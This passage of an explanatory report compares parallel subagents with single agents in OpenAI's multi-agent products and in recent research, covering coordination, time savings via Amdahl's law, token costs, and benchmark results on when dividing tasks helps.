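With nine proposals, the root could start three subagents in each of three rounds, one per proposal, or start three subagents once and give each three proposals. The first option gives every proposal a fresh context. The second leaves fewer agents to coordinate and lets each one compare its three proposals directly.

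The beta has no fixed limit on the total number of subagents or the depth of the tree. A root that keeps starting new subagents as earlier ones finish could use dozens while staying within the default. The API setting that caps the number of tool calls doesn't work with the beta, so developers who want to keep a task small have to rely mainly on their instructions and the model's judgment.

### When one agent is the better choice

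OpenAI recommends a single agent when each step depends on the one before it. After choosing a supplier, the charity might want a contract and then a letter to staff explaining what the contract requires of them. If the root assigned these to two subagents, the second would have to wait for the contract, or guess its terms and probably redo the letter.

It also recommends a single agent for short tasks. For example, if the manager only wants the phone number on each proposal's first page, the root agent can read the three pages in the time it would take to write three assignments.

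Subagents can also conflict when they change the same file or other shared resource. Suppose two subagents open the same budget spreadsheet, one to add Alder's costs and the other to add Birch's. If each saves the whole file, the second save can erase the first agent's changes. Separate contexts don't prevent this, since the file is still shared. In the Agents API, for example, all subagents share one file system, and OpenAI says that agents editing the same files have to coordinate.

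Codex has the same difficulty. According to CSDN, it doesn't automatically lock a file while an agent is editing it. The description of its "worker" subagents includes instructions for the main agent to make workers responsible for particular files and warn them not to undo each other's changes. OpenAI suggests starting with tasks that mostly involve reading, such as research and summaries, and being more careful when several agents write at the same time. For the charity, each subagent could send its figures to the root, and only the root would edit the spreadsheet.

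Plugins could cause the same problem in GPT-6 Pro. Two agents arranging meetings with different suppliers could each see that Tuesday at 10 is free and book it.

How long some tasks take depends mostly on one slow operation outside the model. If the charity's old database takes an hour to export its records, extra agents can't shorten that hour. The root could give them other work in the meantime, but only work that doesn't need the exported records.

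OpenAI advises against using the beta when a developer needs a fixed sequence of steps. The root agent decides during the task how to divide the work, and it may divide two similar requests differently. A company that has to run the same checks in the same order on every invoice would do better to program those steps itself.

### Subagents in Codex, Work and the Agents API

OpenAI made subagents generally available in Codex on 16 March 2026, after several weeks of testing, according to Willison's *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex* (2026). Codex comes with an "explorer" for reading code, a "worker" for making changes and a general-purpose "default" agent. Users can also define their own subagents.

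Codex also lets users choose a different model for a subagent. By default, a subagent inherits the lead agent's model and level of thinking, but OpenAI suggests the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra for lighter work such as quick scans. The lead agent in Codex may therefore be more capable than its subagents, whereas all agents in the beta use the same model.

The version of Codex that runs on a user's own computer delegates work to subagents when the user asks. It can also do so when a project's instructions or a skill (a reusable set of instructions for a particular kind of task) call for it. According to CSDN, the model's instructions in an earlier version stated that a request for depth, thoroughness or research did not count as permission to start subagents.

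In Work, users have to ask for subagents at every level of thinking except Ultra, where ChatGPT can delegate without being asked if parallel agents would significantly improve the speed or quality of the work. OpenAI introduced Ultra in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists it as available to Pro and Enterprise users in Work, and to subscribers on Plus and higher plans in Codex.

Ultra's default of four agents matches the beta's default of three subagents plus the root, although OpenAI hasn't said whether the four include the lead agent. Ultra also uses the highest level of thinking, so switching to it changes more than the number of agents.

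The Agents API is for developers who want OpenAI's software to manage an agent over a whole session. Developers enable delegation when they create the session, and the main agent can then run up to six subagents at once by default. In the examples in OpenAI's documentation, the instructions specify what the main agent should delegate.

Subagents there can use web search and any outside services the developer has connected, with the same login credentials as the main agent. Unlike agents in the beta, they can't call functions in the developer's own program.

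| Version | Who starts delegation | Default number of subagents at once |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent beta | The model, if the developer has enabled it | 3 |
| Agents API | The model, if the developer has enabled it for the session | 6 |
| Codex on the user's computer | The user, or instructions in a project or skill | Codex chooses |
| Work below Ultra | The user | Not specified |
| Work at Ultra | The user or the model | 3, if the four agents include the lead |
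| GPT-6 Pro in Chat | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

In August, after explaining how developers could enable the multi-agent beta in the API, OpenAI added that this was "also how the ultra capability setting in ChatGPT works". The statement concerned GPT-5.6, but OpenAI probably used a similar system for GPT-6 Pro two months later, since it already had one that served both developers and ChatGPT users.

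If so, GPT-6 Pro might start agents on its own, as Ultra does, or only when the user asks, as Work does at lower levels. Starting them on its own seems more likely, because Pro is the highest setting in Chat and the release notes contain no instruction to request the agents. Either way, users can ask it to divide a task. For subagents in Work and Codex, OpenAI recommends explaining how to divide the work, whether to wait for every agent, and what each should return. The manager could write, "Use one agent for each proposal, wait for all three, and give me a table of costs with page numbers."

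## How much time parallel agents save, and what they cost

If the charity's manager asks for one agent per proposal and tells ChatGPT to wait for all three, she waits until the slowest agent finishes. One agent might finish a 20-page proposal long before another finishes a 300-page one, but the lead agent needs both sets of findings to complete the comparison.

### The longest part sets the pace

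When the parts don't depend on each other and every part has its own agent, the wait is:

> elapsed time = planning + longest part + merging

Suppose planning takes 2 minutes, the task has four parts of 6 minutes each, and merging the results takes 3 minutes. One agent doing everything in turn needs 2 + 24 + 3 = 29 minutes. With four subagents, the parts run at the same time and the task takes 2 + 6 + 3 = 11 minutes.

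If only three subagents can be active at once, the default in the multi-agent beta, the fourth part has to wait for another part to finish. The parts then take 12 minutes and the whole task takes 17. The lead agent could avoid the delay by doing the fourth part itself, but that part's material would then fill up its context.

Uneven parts have a similar effect. If the four parts take 3, 4, 5 and 12 minutes, they still add up to 24 minutes of work, but the task takes 2 + 12 + 3 = 17 minutes even with four subagents. Three of the four are idle for more than half of those 12 minutes. With three active subagents, the task still takes 17 minutes if the 12-minute part starts immediately, but 20 minutes if it starts last.

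A lead agent can therefore save more time by splitting the longest part than by adding agents elsewhere. If it split the 12-minute part into two 6-minute parts, five subagents would finish the whole task in 11 minutes. This is hard because the lead agent has to estimate how long each part will take before a subagent has started it.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the work a computer can't do in parallel limits the benefit of adding processors. The same applies to agents. If p is the share of a single agent's time that several agents can divide equally, and n is the number of agents, then:

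> speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

In the example with equal parts, agents can divide 24 of the 29 minutes, so p is about 83%. Four agents make the task 2.6 times as fast. Eight agents, each with a 3-minute part, make it 3.6 times as fast and finish in 8 minutes, only 3 minutes sooner than four agents. However many agents there are, the task takes more than the 5 minutes needed for planning and merging.

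Amdahl's law assumes that those 5 minutes stay the same, but the lead agent has to write more assignments and read more reports as the number of agents grows. Suppose planning takes 30 seconds per assignment and merging takes 45 seconds per report. With four agents, planning still takes 2 minutes and merging 3. Eight agents would need 13 minutes in total, and twenty-four would need 31 minutes, longer than one agent working alone.

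The 29-minute baseline may also overstate the speedup from parallel agents. A single agent has no assignments to write and no separate reports to reconcile, so it might finish in little more than the 24 minutes of actual work. Against a 24-minute baseline, four subagents would be only 2.2 times as fast.

### Slow tools and waiting

Agents spend part of their time waiting for tools. If four websites each take a minute to respond, four agents can wait for all of them during the same minute. A single agent can sometimes do the same. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company Moonshot, describes a search tool that accepts several queries at once. Because an agent with such a tool already works partly in parallel, adding subagents saves less time.

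Extra agents help less when they all need the same slow tool. Suppose each of four 6-minute parts begins with a 4-minute search in an archive that handles one request at a time. The four searches take 16 minutes however many agents there are, and the last agent then has 2 minutes of other work. With planning and merging, the task takes 23 minutes, instead of 11 if the searches could run at the same time.

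In the multi-agent beta, an agent can also lose time when it needs a result from the developer's own program. According to OpenAI's guide, if the task runs over an ordinary web request, the agent has to wait until every other agent has finished or paused. Suppose it pauses after 1 minute with 5 minutes of work left, while the others work for 6 minutes. It can't resume until minute 6, so it finishes at minute 11 and raises the task's total time from 11 minutes to 16.

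This delay may not affect GPT-6 Pro. Tools that run on OpenAI's servers, such as web search, don't need a result from a developer's program.

### How Moonshot trained Agent Swarm

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in early 2026, has a parallel-agent feature called Agent Swarm. Moonshot trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, gets a score for each attempt, and gradually becomes more likely to do what scored well.

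Only the lead agent learned from this training. The subagents ran on fixed earlier versions of the model. Moonshot's reason was that the correctness of the final answer doesn't show how well each subagent did its part. Training the subagents on the final score would sometimes have penalized good work. To save computation, Moonshot started with small models as subagents and switched to larger ones later.

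The score depended mainly on the quality of the final result. Moonshot added a bonus for starting subagents, because lead agents otherwise tended to end up doing everything themselves. That bonus alone would have encouraged a lead agent to start many subagents without dividing the task sensibly, so Moonshot added a second bonus for subagents that completed their assignments. It reduced both bonuses to zero over the course of training, leaving only the quality of the result.

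Outside researchers can't fully check how much each of these choices contributed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that Moonshot didn't publish enough about its data, training software and comparison runs for anyone else to reproduce the method. The paper also describes the first bonus as a reward for genuine speedup, but Moonshot's report describes it as a reward for starting subagents. A separate limit on what Moonshot calls critical steps created the pressure to be fast.

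A step is roughly one use of a tool. For each stage of a task, Moonshot counts the lead agent's own steps and adds those of the subagent that took the most:

> critical steps = sum over all stages of (lead agent's steps + steps of the busiest subagent)

If the lead agent takes one step to start four subagents, and they take 3, 4, 5 and 12 steps, the stage counts as 13 critical steps, the lead agent's one plus the slowest subagent's 12. Splitting the 12-step assignment into two 6-step ones reduces the count to 7. Moonshot wrote in a post on its Kimi website that extra subtasks help only if they shorten this critical path.

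Critical steps are only a rough measure of time, since opening a short web page and running a long program can each count as one step. They also don't measure the total amount of work. When four subagents take 12 steps each in parallel, that counts as 13 critical steps, including one by the lead agent, but the system carries out 49 steps in total.

### Measured time savings

Moonshot measured how long Agent Swarm and a single agent each took to reach a given score on WideSearch, a benchmark in which a model must collect many pieces of information from different sources. Wrong and missing entries both lower the score.

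The swarm was 3 times as fast as the single agent at reaching a score of 30%, and 4.5 times as fast at reaching 70%. To reach 30%, the single agent took about 1.8 times a reference time and the swarm about 0.6 times. To reach 70%, the single agent took more than 7 times the reference time and the swarm about 1.6 times. *Kimi K2.5* gives these times only as multiples, not in minutes. It limits the lead agent and each subagent to 100 steps each, but doesn't state how many subagents took part in the timed runs.

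Moonshot's best figure, a speedup of 4.5, probably took at least five agents working at once. Four agents doing the same work as the single agent, at the same speed, could be at most 4 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, a speedup of 4.5 would mean that at least 78% of the single agent's time went into work that could run in parallel. OpenAI's default of three subagents could not match Moonshot's figure just by dividing the work, even if the lead agent worked alongside them as a fourth.

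WideSearch also suits parallel agents unusually well because its entries are mostly independent. Moonshot gives another example, a set of 32 videos with 24 hours of game footage. The lead agent started one subagent per video, and later nine more to cut short clips. The files were already separate, so the lead agent didn't have to work out where to split the task. Comparing three suppliers has fewer natural parts, and writing one persuasive letter may have none.

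*SwarmBench* (August 2026), a benchmark of how well models lead subagents, has separate measures for the number of subagents at work and the time they save. Its "parallelism rate" is the average number of subagents running at once. Its "parallelism gain" compares the time a run took with the time it would have taken if the subagents had worked one at a time. Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate of the models tested, but its gain was no better than that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a slightly lower rate. *SwarmBench* attributes such differences to how well the lead agent avoids unnecessary waiting and repeated work.

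The example with parts of 3, 4, 5 and 12 minutes shows how this can happen. On average, two subagents are active during the 12 minutes of work. If a fifth subagent repeated the 12-minute part, the average would rise to three, but the user would wait just as long.

Repeated work could increase the apparent gain, depending on how the benchmark counts it. If the sequential time includes the extra 12 minutes of repeated work, that time rises from 29 minutes to 41, and the apparent gain rises from 1.7 to 2.4, although the task still takes 17 minutes. A comparison with a single agent that does the task separately, as in Moonshot's test, is more useful to a user.

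In July 2026, OpenAI compared Ultra mode's default four agents with one agent on SEC-Bench Pro, BrowseComp (a test of web research) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (a test of work with text commands). It also tried 16 agents on BrowseComp and SEC-Bench Pro. OpenAI charted the results and concluded that parallel agents reached "stronger results in less time", but its announcement doesn't give a figure for the time saved.

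OpenAI also estimated the times by simulating them from the way its models behave in normal use, instead of recording how long users waited. It warned that real results "may vary substantially". For runs with several agents, it used the lead agent's time. That is reasonable if the lead agent waits for all the reports, because its time then includes the wait.

The simulation's times are also based on OpenAI's fast service, but its costs are based on standard prices. For GPT-5.6 in Work and Codex, OpenAI charges Enterprise customers who pay by the token twice the standard rate for fast mode. Customers who wanted the speeds in the charts would therefore probably pay more than the charts show.

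### The "faster responses" in GPT-6 Pro

None of these measurements covers GPT-6 Pro. Its "faster responses" may be unrelated to the agents, since OpenAI listed the two changes separately.

Parallel agents can't speed up a request that has only one part. If GPT-6 Pro now answers such requests sooner, something else must be responsible. A subscriber could test whether it does by timing one, but would need a response time from before the update for comparison. The agents could also make some answers slower, for example if the lead agent sends three subagents to research a question it could have answered with one search.

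OpenAI's customer story about a company called Parallel is about GPT-6 Astra, so it isn't evidence about the parallel agents in GPT-6 Pro.

### Counting the tokens

Four subagents that each work for 6 minutes do 24 minutes of work in total. Working in parallel shortens the user's wait but doesn't by itself reduce token use, and coordinating the agents takes additional tokens.

OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists developer prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the models that support the multi-agent beta. In November 2026, the model cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Cached input, which is text the system recently processed and kept for reuse, cost $0.40 per million tokens.

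If the lead agent passes a full 50,000-token conversation to each of four subagents, they take in a total of 200,000 tokens before doing any work. This costs $1.60 at the ordinary price, or $0.08 if all of the text comes from the cache.

OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store text in the cache for 30 minutes, or $0.50 for this conversation. Without caching, it would cost $0.40 for the lead agent to read the conversation. If the storage price replaces the ordinary input price, caching adds $0.10 to that cost and saves $1.52 on the four copies.

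Caching generally requires two contexts to be identical from the beginning. A subagent that inherits only the last three turns starts with different text, so it might miss the discount, but it would also have much less to read.

The other extra costs depend on the task. The table adds some plausible amounts for four subagents:

| Extra work | Additional tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the 50,000-token conversation four times | 200,000 input | $0.08 cached, $1.60 uncached |
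| Sending four assignments of 250 tokens | 1,000 output and 1,000 input | $0.05 |
| Returning four reports of 2,000 tokens | 8,000 output and 8,000 input | $0.38 |
| Repeating a search three times, with 10,000 tokens of results each time | 30,000 input | $0.27 |
| Thinking about how to merge the reports | 5,000 output | $0.20 |
| Total | | $0.98 cached, $2.50 uncached |

A message costs money twice, once when an agent writes it and again when another agent reads it. Repeated searches also waste money, including OpenAI's fee of 1 cent per web search. They can easily happen when four agents start with the same question and can't see each other's results.

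### How separate contexts can save tokens

After each tool result, a model normally processes the agent's whole context again, most of it at the cached price. When an agent collects a lot of material, everything it has already read therefore adds a little to the cost of each later step.

Suppose each of the four parts involves 20 tool results of 2,000 tokens. A single agent keeps all 80 results in one context and rereads 6.3 million tokens of earlier results by the end, which costs $2.53. Four subagents reread a total of 1.5 million tokens, which costs $0.61, because each rereads only the results from its own part.

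Separate contexts save $1.92 in this example, which is more than the $0.98 of extra costs when the conversation is cached but less than the $2.50 when it isn't. Compaction would reduce the saving, because a single agent could shorten its older results instead of rereading them in full.

So dividing a long task doesn't have to cost more. OpenAI nevertheless warns developers that adding subagents can increase token usage, and Ultra does use more. This is probably because several agents can follow more leads and run more checks, so together they do more work than one agent would have done. If the extra work improves the answer, it may be worth the price, but a user who only wanted the same answer sooner pays for work they didn't ask for.

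Developers can also pay for a faster version of the model. OpenAI's Ultrafast service for GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. It speeds up planning and merging as well, and works for tasks that can't be split. But it doesn't make slow websites respond faster, and the higher rate applies to every token. A task that costs $5 at the standard rate would cost $15 at the initial Ultrafast rate, whereas coordinating four subagents in the example adds $0.98 to $2.50 before any saving from separate contexts.

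### Message limits instead of a token bill

Most people who use GPT-6 Pro in Chat have a message limit and don't pay per token. OpenAI hasn't said how agents count towards that limit. In the Codex desktop app, the usage total for each recent chat includes work by subagents, according to OpenAI's help page on Astra usage, but OpenAI's page on the Pro plans has no similar statement about GPT-6 Pro messages.

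If a request with several agents counts as one message, OpenAI has a financial reason to use few agents, or to start them only when a task clearly has several parts.

Some Enterprise customers pay by the token for GPT-6 Pro. OpenAI's rate card for them lists $10 per million input tokens, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. At those prices, copying the 50,000-token conversation to four subagents would cost $2.00, or $0.20 if fully cached.

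The rate card includes "delegated workers" in the charges for Work and Codex. For Chat, it bases the charge on the model and the tokens used, without mentioning agents, which probably means that subagents' tokens count there too. An administrator could look for evidence by comparing the token charges for similar GPT-6 Pro requests before and after the update, although a change in how long the model thinks would also affect the bill.

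## Whether several agents do better work than one

In August, OpenAI told developers that spreading a complex task across several agents brings "higher intelligence" as well as speed. In its guide to the multi-agent beta, OpenAI says the answers might improve because separate contexts keep unrelated lines of work from interfering with each other, and because comparing independent findings "improves coverage".

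A third possible reason is that a team usually uses more tokens, and more computation often improves an answer however the system uses it. An experiment can test whether dividing the task itself helps only if the single agent can use as much computation as the team.

How subscribers should write a request depends on whether an improvement comes from dividing the task or only from the extra computation. Asking for one agent per supplier makes sense if the division helps, but if only the extra computation does, a single agent that works for longer would do just as well.

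### What Ultra added to GPT-5.6

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it published scores for the Sol model with and without Ultra mode on three tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | With Ultra (four agents) | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (finding security flaws) | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |

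The gains are small in percentage points, partly because the model already passed most of the tests. On SEC-Bench Pro, which left more room to improve, the new model added 25 points to GPT-5.5's score of 45.8%, while Ultra's additional agents added only 3 more.

OpenAI makes the comparison less clear by crediting GPT-5.6 Sol in the text with a record 92.2% on BrowseComp, when the table shows that this is the Ultra score.

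Ultra also uses more tokens, and the table has no score for a single agent using the same number. The table therefore supports only the claim that switching to Ultra gave somewhat better results on these tests. One agent might have closed the gap by working longer, or by making several attempts and choosing among them.

### Why the budgets have to match

A 2025 experiment by Choi and colleagues shows how much the choice of comparison matters. They tested debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. On average, across 14 combinations of a model and a test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and five debating agents were right 71.5% of the time. A simple vote among the five agents' answers from before the debate was right 74.7% of the time and used fewer tokens than the debate.

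Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reports these figures in a review of nine published studies and proposes a rule for reading such comparisons. A team shows a real gain only if it beats a single agent that used at least as many tokens. Suppose a team scores 70% with 400,000 tokens and a single agent scores 65% with 100,000. The team may have scored higher only because it used more tokens. If the single agent had scored 72% with its 100,000 tokens, the team would clearly have added nothing.

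Many published gains from teams of agents disappear when the single model can answer several times and combine the results. In the comparisons that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined, a team beat a single answer from one model 123 times, but in 53 of those cases it was no longer ahead of the model's combined answers. The review doesn't show how often teams fail in general, because six of the nine studies were designed to test claims about teams sceptically.

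Researchers have also defined "equal" in different ways, matching thinking tokens, model calls, steps or money, and the choice affects whether the comparison favours one agent or several. For example, a limit on total tokens counts every copy of the conversation that subagents inherit, but a limit on thinking tokens does not.

### Questions that need several facts in a row

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single-agent and multi-agent systems that use the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before its final answer. The questions required linking several facts, for example to find the founding year of the university where the architect of a certain bridge studied. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

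They compared one agent with five kinds of team. One of the five resembles OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Pro. A planner splits the question into parts, several agents work on the parts at the same time, and another agent combines their findings. The table gives the average share of correct answers for that team, for a single agent and for a debating team:

| Maximum thinking tokens | One agent | Parts divided among agents | Debate |
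|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

The teams were ahead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. With more tokens, the single agent did better than the team that divided the question and about as well as the agents that debated.

There were exceptions. On the harder of the two question sets, with a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 41.9% to 47.0%. But the single agent achieved most of that gain, reaching 45.5%, when Tran and Kiela told it to consider different interpretations before answering.

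They also give a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. A subagent's report is made from the material it has read, so the report can't contain more information about the right answer than the material did. In the notation of information theory, if Y is the right answer, C the full context and M the messages that agents write from it, then:

> I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is the amount of information that one thing gives about another. An ideal reader with the full context would therefore do at least as well as one who saw only the reports. But a real model can overlook a sentence on page 200. The argument also assumes that the material is fixed, whereas four agents searching the web might find documents that one agent would never have opened.

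The experiment didn't cover that case, because the agents had no tools. Among uses of GPT-6 Pro, the experiment is closest to asking a single difficult question that the model has to reason through. Tran and Kiela also cite Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which described its own multi-agent research system in June 2025. They say that even Anthropic attributed much of the apparent advantage of teams to extra computation.

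### Tasks that divide well and tasks that don't

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave the agents tools and much more varied work. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, with the same tools and instructions. To keep the comparison fair, they let the single agent take more steps than each team member.

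One of the four designs has a lead agent that assigns work and checks the results. Its average success rates varied enormously from task to task:

| Task | One agent | Team with a lead agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% |
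| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

The software and command-line figures are the least certain, because each model attempted only 20 of those tasks in each arrangement. The two extreme results come from larger samples, and records of the agents' actions help explain them.

In one financial task about a merger, a single agent searched the news, looked briefly at company filings and then explored one lead after another without covering enough of the topic. In the team, one agent covered the news and regulation, another the filings and a third the effect on operations. Each could go into depth without knowing what the others had found.

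The Minecraft tasks had no such parts. To make a wall from diorite, a type of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, but only the third had anything useful to do.

Kim and colleagues describe the total reasoning tokens as equal, at about 4,800 per trial, but their efficiency figures don't fit this well. The single agent and the team with a lead agent had almost the same overall success rate, yet the single agent had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens. By that measure, the team must have used about three times as many tokens, perhaps because the count includes messages between agents. If so, extra computation may explain some of the gain in finance, and the losses elsewhere are worse than they look.

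Across all the tasks, adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This finding held up best in the statistical checks. It matters for GPT-6 Pro because its underlying model is far stronger than any of the nine, so a single agent would probably pass 45% on more tasks. But 45% can't be a fixed limit, because Ultra improved on single-agent scores of 71% to 90%. Ultra could use more tokens, and OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to coordinate agents.

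### Results from newer models

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, repeated this kind of comparison with two recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family. The single agent ran in Codex. Against it they set three existing methods for organising a team and a new one of their own, called SAIGE, all with at most four agents. These are the scores for GPT-5.6 Luna:

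| Test | One agent | Three existing team methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 | 75.1 |
| NL2Repo (writing a whole program) | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 | 55.7 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 | 74.4 |

Every team did worse than the single agent on the two programming tests, but most did better on research and everyday tasks. The results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed much the same pattern.

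Yuan and colleagues explain the difference with bridge edges. They draw each task as a network in which a line connects two steps if the later one needs the result of the earlier one. A bridge edge is a line whose removal would separate two parts of the network. In a comparison of suppliers, everything learned about Birch reaches the final answer through one short report, so that link is a good place to divide the work. In a large program, a change to one file can affect many others, so there are few good places to divide the work.

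The team methods didn't get the same budget as the single agent, but the paper gives the token totals. On the everyday tasks, SAIGE used 224 million input tokens and 4 million output tokens, while the single agent used 236 million and 3 million. At OpenAI's July prices for Luna, without caching, that would cost about $248 for SAIGE and $254 for the single agent. The research reports would cost about $3,040 with SAIGE and $3,080 with the single agent. If all the input had come from the cache, SAIGE would have cost about 12% more than the single agent on the everyday tasks and 23% more on the reports.

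A gain of 12 points at nearly the same cost is the best evidence here that dividing a task can by itself improve the answer. The result comes from the method's inventors, though, and outside researchers might not gain as much. It also isn't evidence for working in parallel, because in the procedure that Yuan and colleagues published, the lead agent starts a subagent and waits for it to finish before continuing. The improvement most likely comes from the agents' separate contexts.

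The results for Terminal-Bench 2.1 seem to contradict OpenAI's. Ultra improved GPT-5.6 Sol's score on that test, while all four methods reduced Luna's, despite using more tokens than the single agent. The two models differ in strength, and OpenAI built Ultra for its own models, whereas Yuan and colleagues added their methods from outside. Neither result shows how well GPT-6 Pro would divide a programming task.

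*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tests more directly whether extra computation explains a team's advantage. GPT-5.5 answered questions about collections of data, first alone and then as an orchestrated team of agents that made 4 to 16 times as many model calls. The researchers then forced the single agent to keep working. In one version, the system rejected any final answer until the agent had made as many calls as the team had on the same question.

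The forced agent closed only a small part of the gap. Unless forced, GPT-5.5 sometimes answered without looking at the data, and when forced, it did a quick lookup rather than a proper investigation. On one test, 98% of the team's runs used the web, compared with 5% of the forced agent's runs.

This favours teams, because an equal budget helps a single agent only if it can use the budget well. But rejecting an agent's answers is a crude way to make it more thorough. A clear instruction to check three named sources might have worked better, and a newer model might not need that instruction.

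### When one context isn't enough

If separate contexts are the main benefit, teams should help most when the material is too long for one agent. *OrchBench* (2026) supports this with simulated tasks. It varied how much text an agent could hold before having to compress older material. Teams outscored the single agent by 0.302 on the benchmark's quality measure when the limit was 16,000 tokens, but by only 0.007 when it was 128,000.

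That small average lead came entirely from the largest problems, which had 100 subtasks each. On these, a single agent had to compress its context 240 times on average, and the teams were still far ahead. On problems with 10, 20 or 50 subtasks, the single agent did better at the higher limit. The simulation tests plans for dividing work, not the finished answers, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

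Tran and Kiela found something similar when they damaged the text given to Qwen3-30B. With 30% of the words replaced by random ones, a single agent still did better than a team that worked in sequence. With 70% replaced, the team was clearly better. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, the single agent stayed ahead.

For the charity choosing a database, this suggests that the length of the proposals matters more than the number of suppliers. A single agent can easily fit three 20-page proposals into one context and compare them side by side. Subagents make more sense if each proposal is 300 pages long, with appendices and price lists.

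### How teams go wrong

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure in teams of agents. People who applied their labels agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues, who built on this work, summarise the failures in three groups: specification, misalignment between agents, and verification.

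Specification failures start with the assignment, as when the charity's lead agent omits the instruction to include tax in prices. The needless division of the Minecraft task is another example. A lead agent can also split a task that has no natural division. Yuan and colleagues found that these false splits were more closely linked to poor results than missed opportunities to divide were. After a false split, a subagent may wait for information that never arrives.

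Misalignment includes cases where one agent doesn't pass on a fact that another needs. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a puzzle with four possible answers. Five agents all saw the facts that favoured a wrong answer, but the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. After discussion, the team was right 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. One agent with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

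The agents mostly failed to share what they knew. In 94% of the puzzles, at least one agent left out a fact that only it had. A slightly larger DeepSeek model did no better in a short follow-up. It got every answer right when working alone and none when working as a team. These models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and they had no lead agent to ask for particular facts. Still, the charity's lead agent could miss Cedar's cancellation fee in the same way.

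Verification failures happen when no agent catches a mistake before the final answer. Tran and Kiela looked at 124 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly alone but wrongly as a team. In 23 of them, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The same thing happened to the single agent in 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right.

Agreement among agents is poor evidence that they are right if they have read each other's work. When five Llama 3.1 8B agents debated general knowledge and reasoning questions, they all settled on the same wrong answer 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% when they worked separately. A lead agent that takes agreement as proof would therefore accept many more mistakes from agents that debate. Subagents that start with separate contexts avoid some of this risk, unless they all receive the same mistaken remark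 from the conversation.

A lead agent that checks the reports can prevent many errors. Kim and colleagues found that single agents left out an important fact or earlier result in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for teams with a lead agent. These teams also contradicted themselves less often. Teams whose reports were joined together without checking did almost no better than single agents on either measure. Having a lead agent introduced a new kind of error, misunderstandings between agents, but only in 1.8% of cases. That rose to 12.4% in teams where subagents could also message each other.

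In the same paper, Kim and colleagues report that teams without any checking amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a lead agent. These figures measure how much extra work the agents' failures caused, not how often the teams failed tasks. The teams failed tasks about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent did.

### How many agents to use

More agents don't keep improving the answer. Using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Yuan and colleagues changed the maximum number of agents in SAIGE and measured the scores on everyday tasks and research reports:

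| Maximum agents | Everyday tasks | Research reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5 | 51.2 |
| 3 | 69.3 | 55.0 |
| 4 | 71.8 | 55.2 |
| 5 | 67.3 | 52.9 |
| 6 | 64.0 | 53.7 |

Both scores were highest with four agents, which is also Ultra's default. The everyday tasks had 2.8 bridge edges on average, so most divided naturally into three or four parts. With six agents, the research reports took more than twice as many input tokens as with four, and the results were worse. Letting subagents start their own subagents also lowered the scores.

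The best number of agents depends on the task. In Moonshot's example of 32 separate videos, one subagent per video made sense. A user who asks GPT-6 Pro for ten agents on a three-part task will probably get repeated work, or parts so small that the agents miss the connections between them.

The strength of the subagents matters too. In web research tests by Kim and colleagues, teams with strong subagents and a weaker lead did better than teams with a strong lead and weaker subagents. GPT-6 Pro could therefore lose much of the quality subscribers expect from Astra if OpenAI used a cheaper model for its subagents.

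### What this means for requests to GPT-6 Pro

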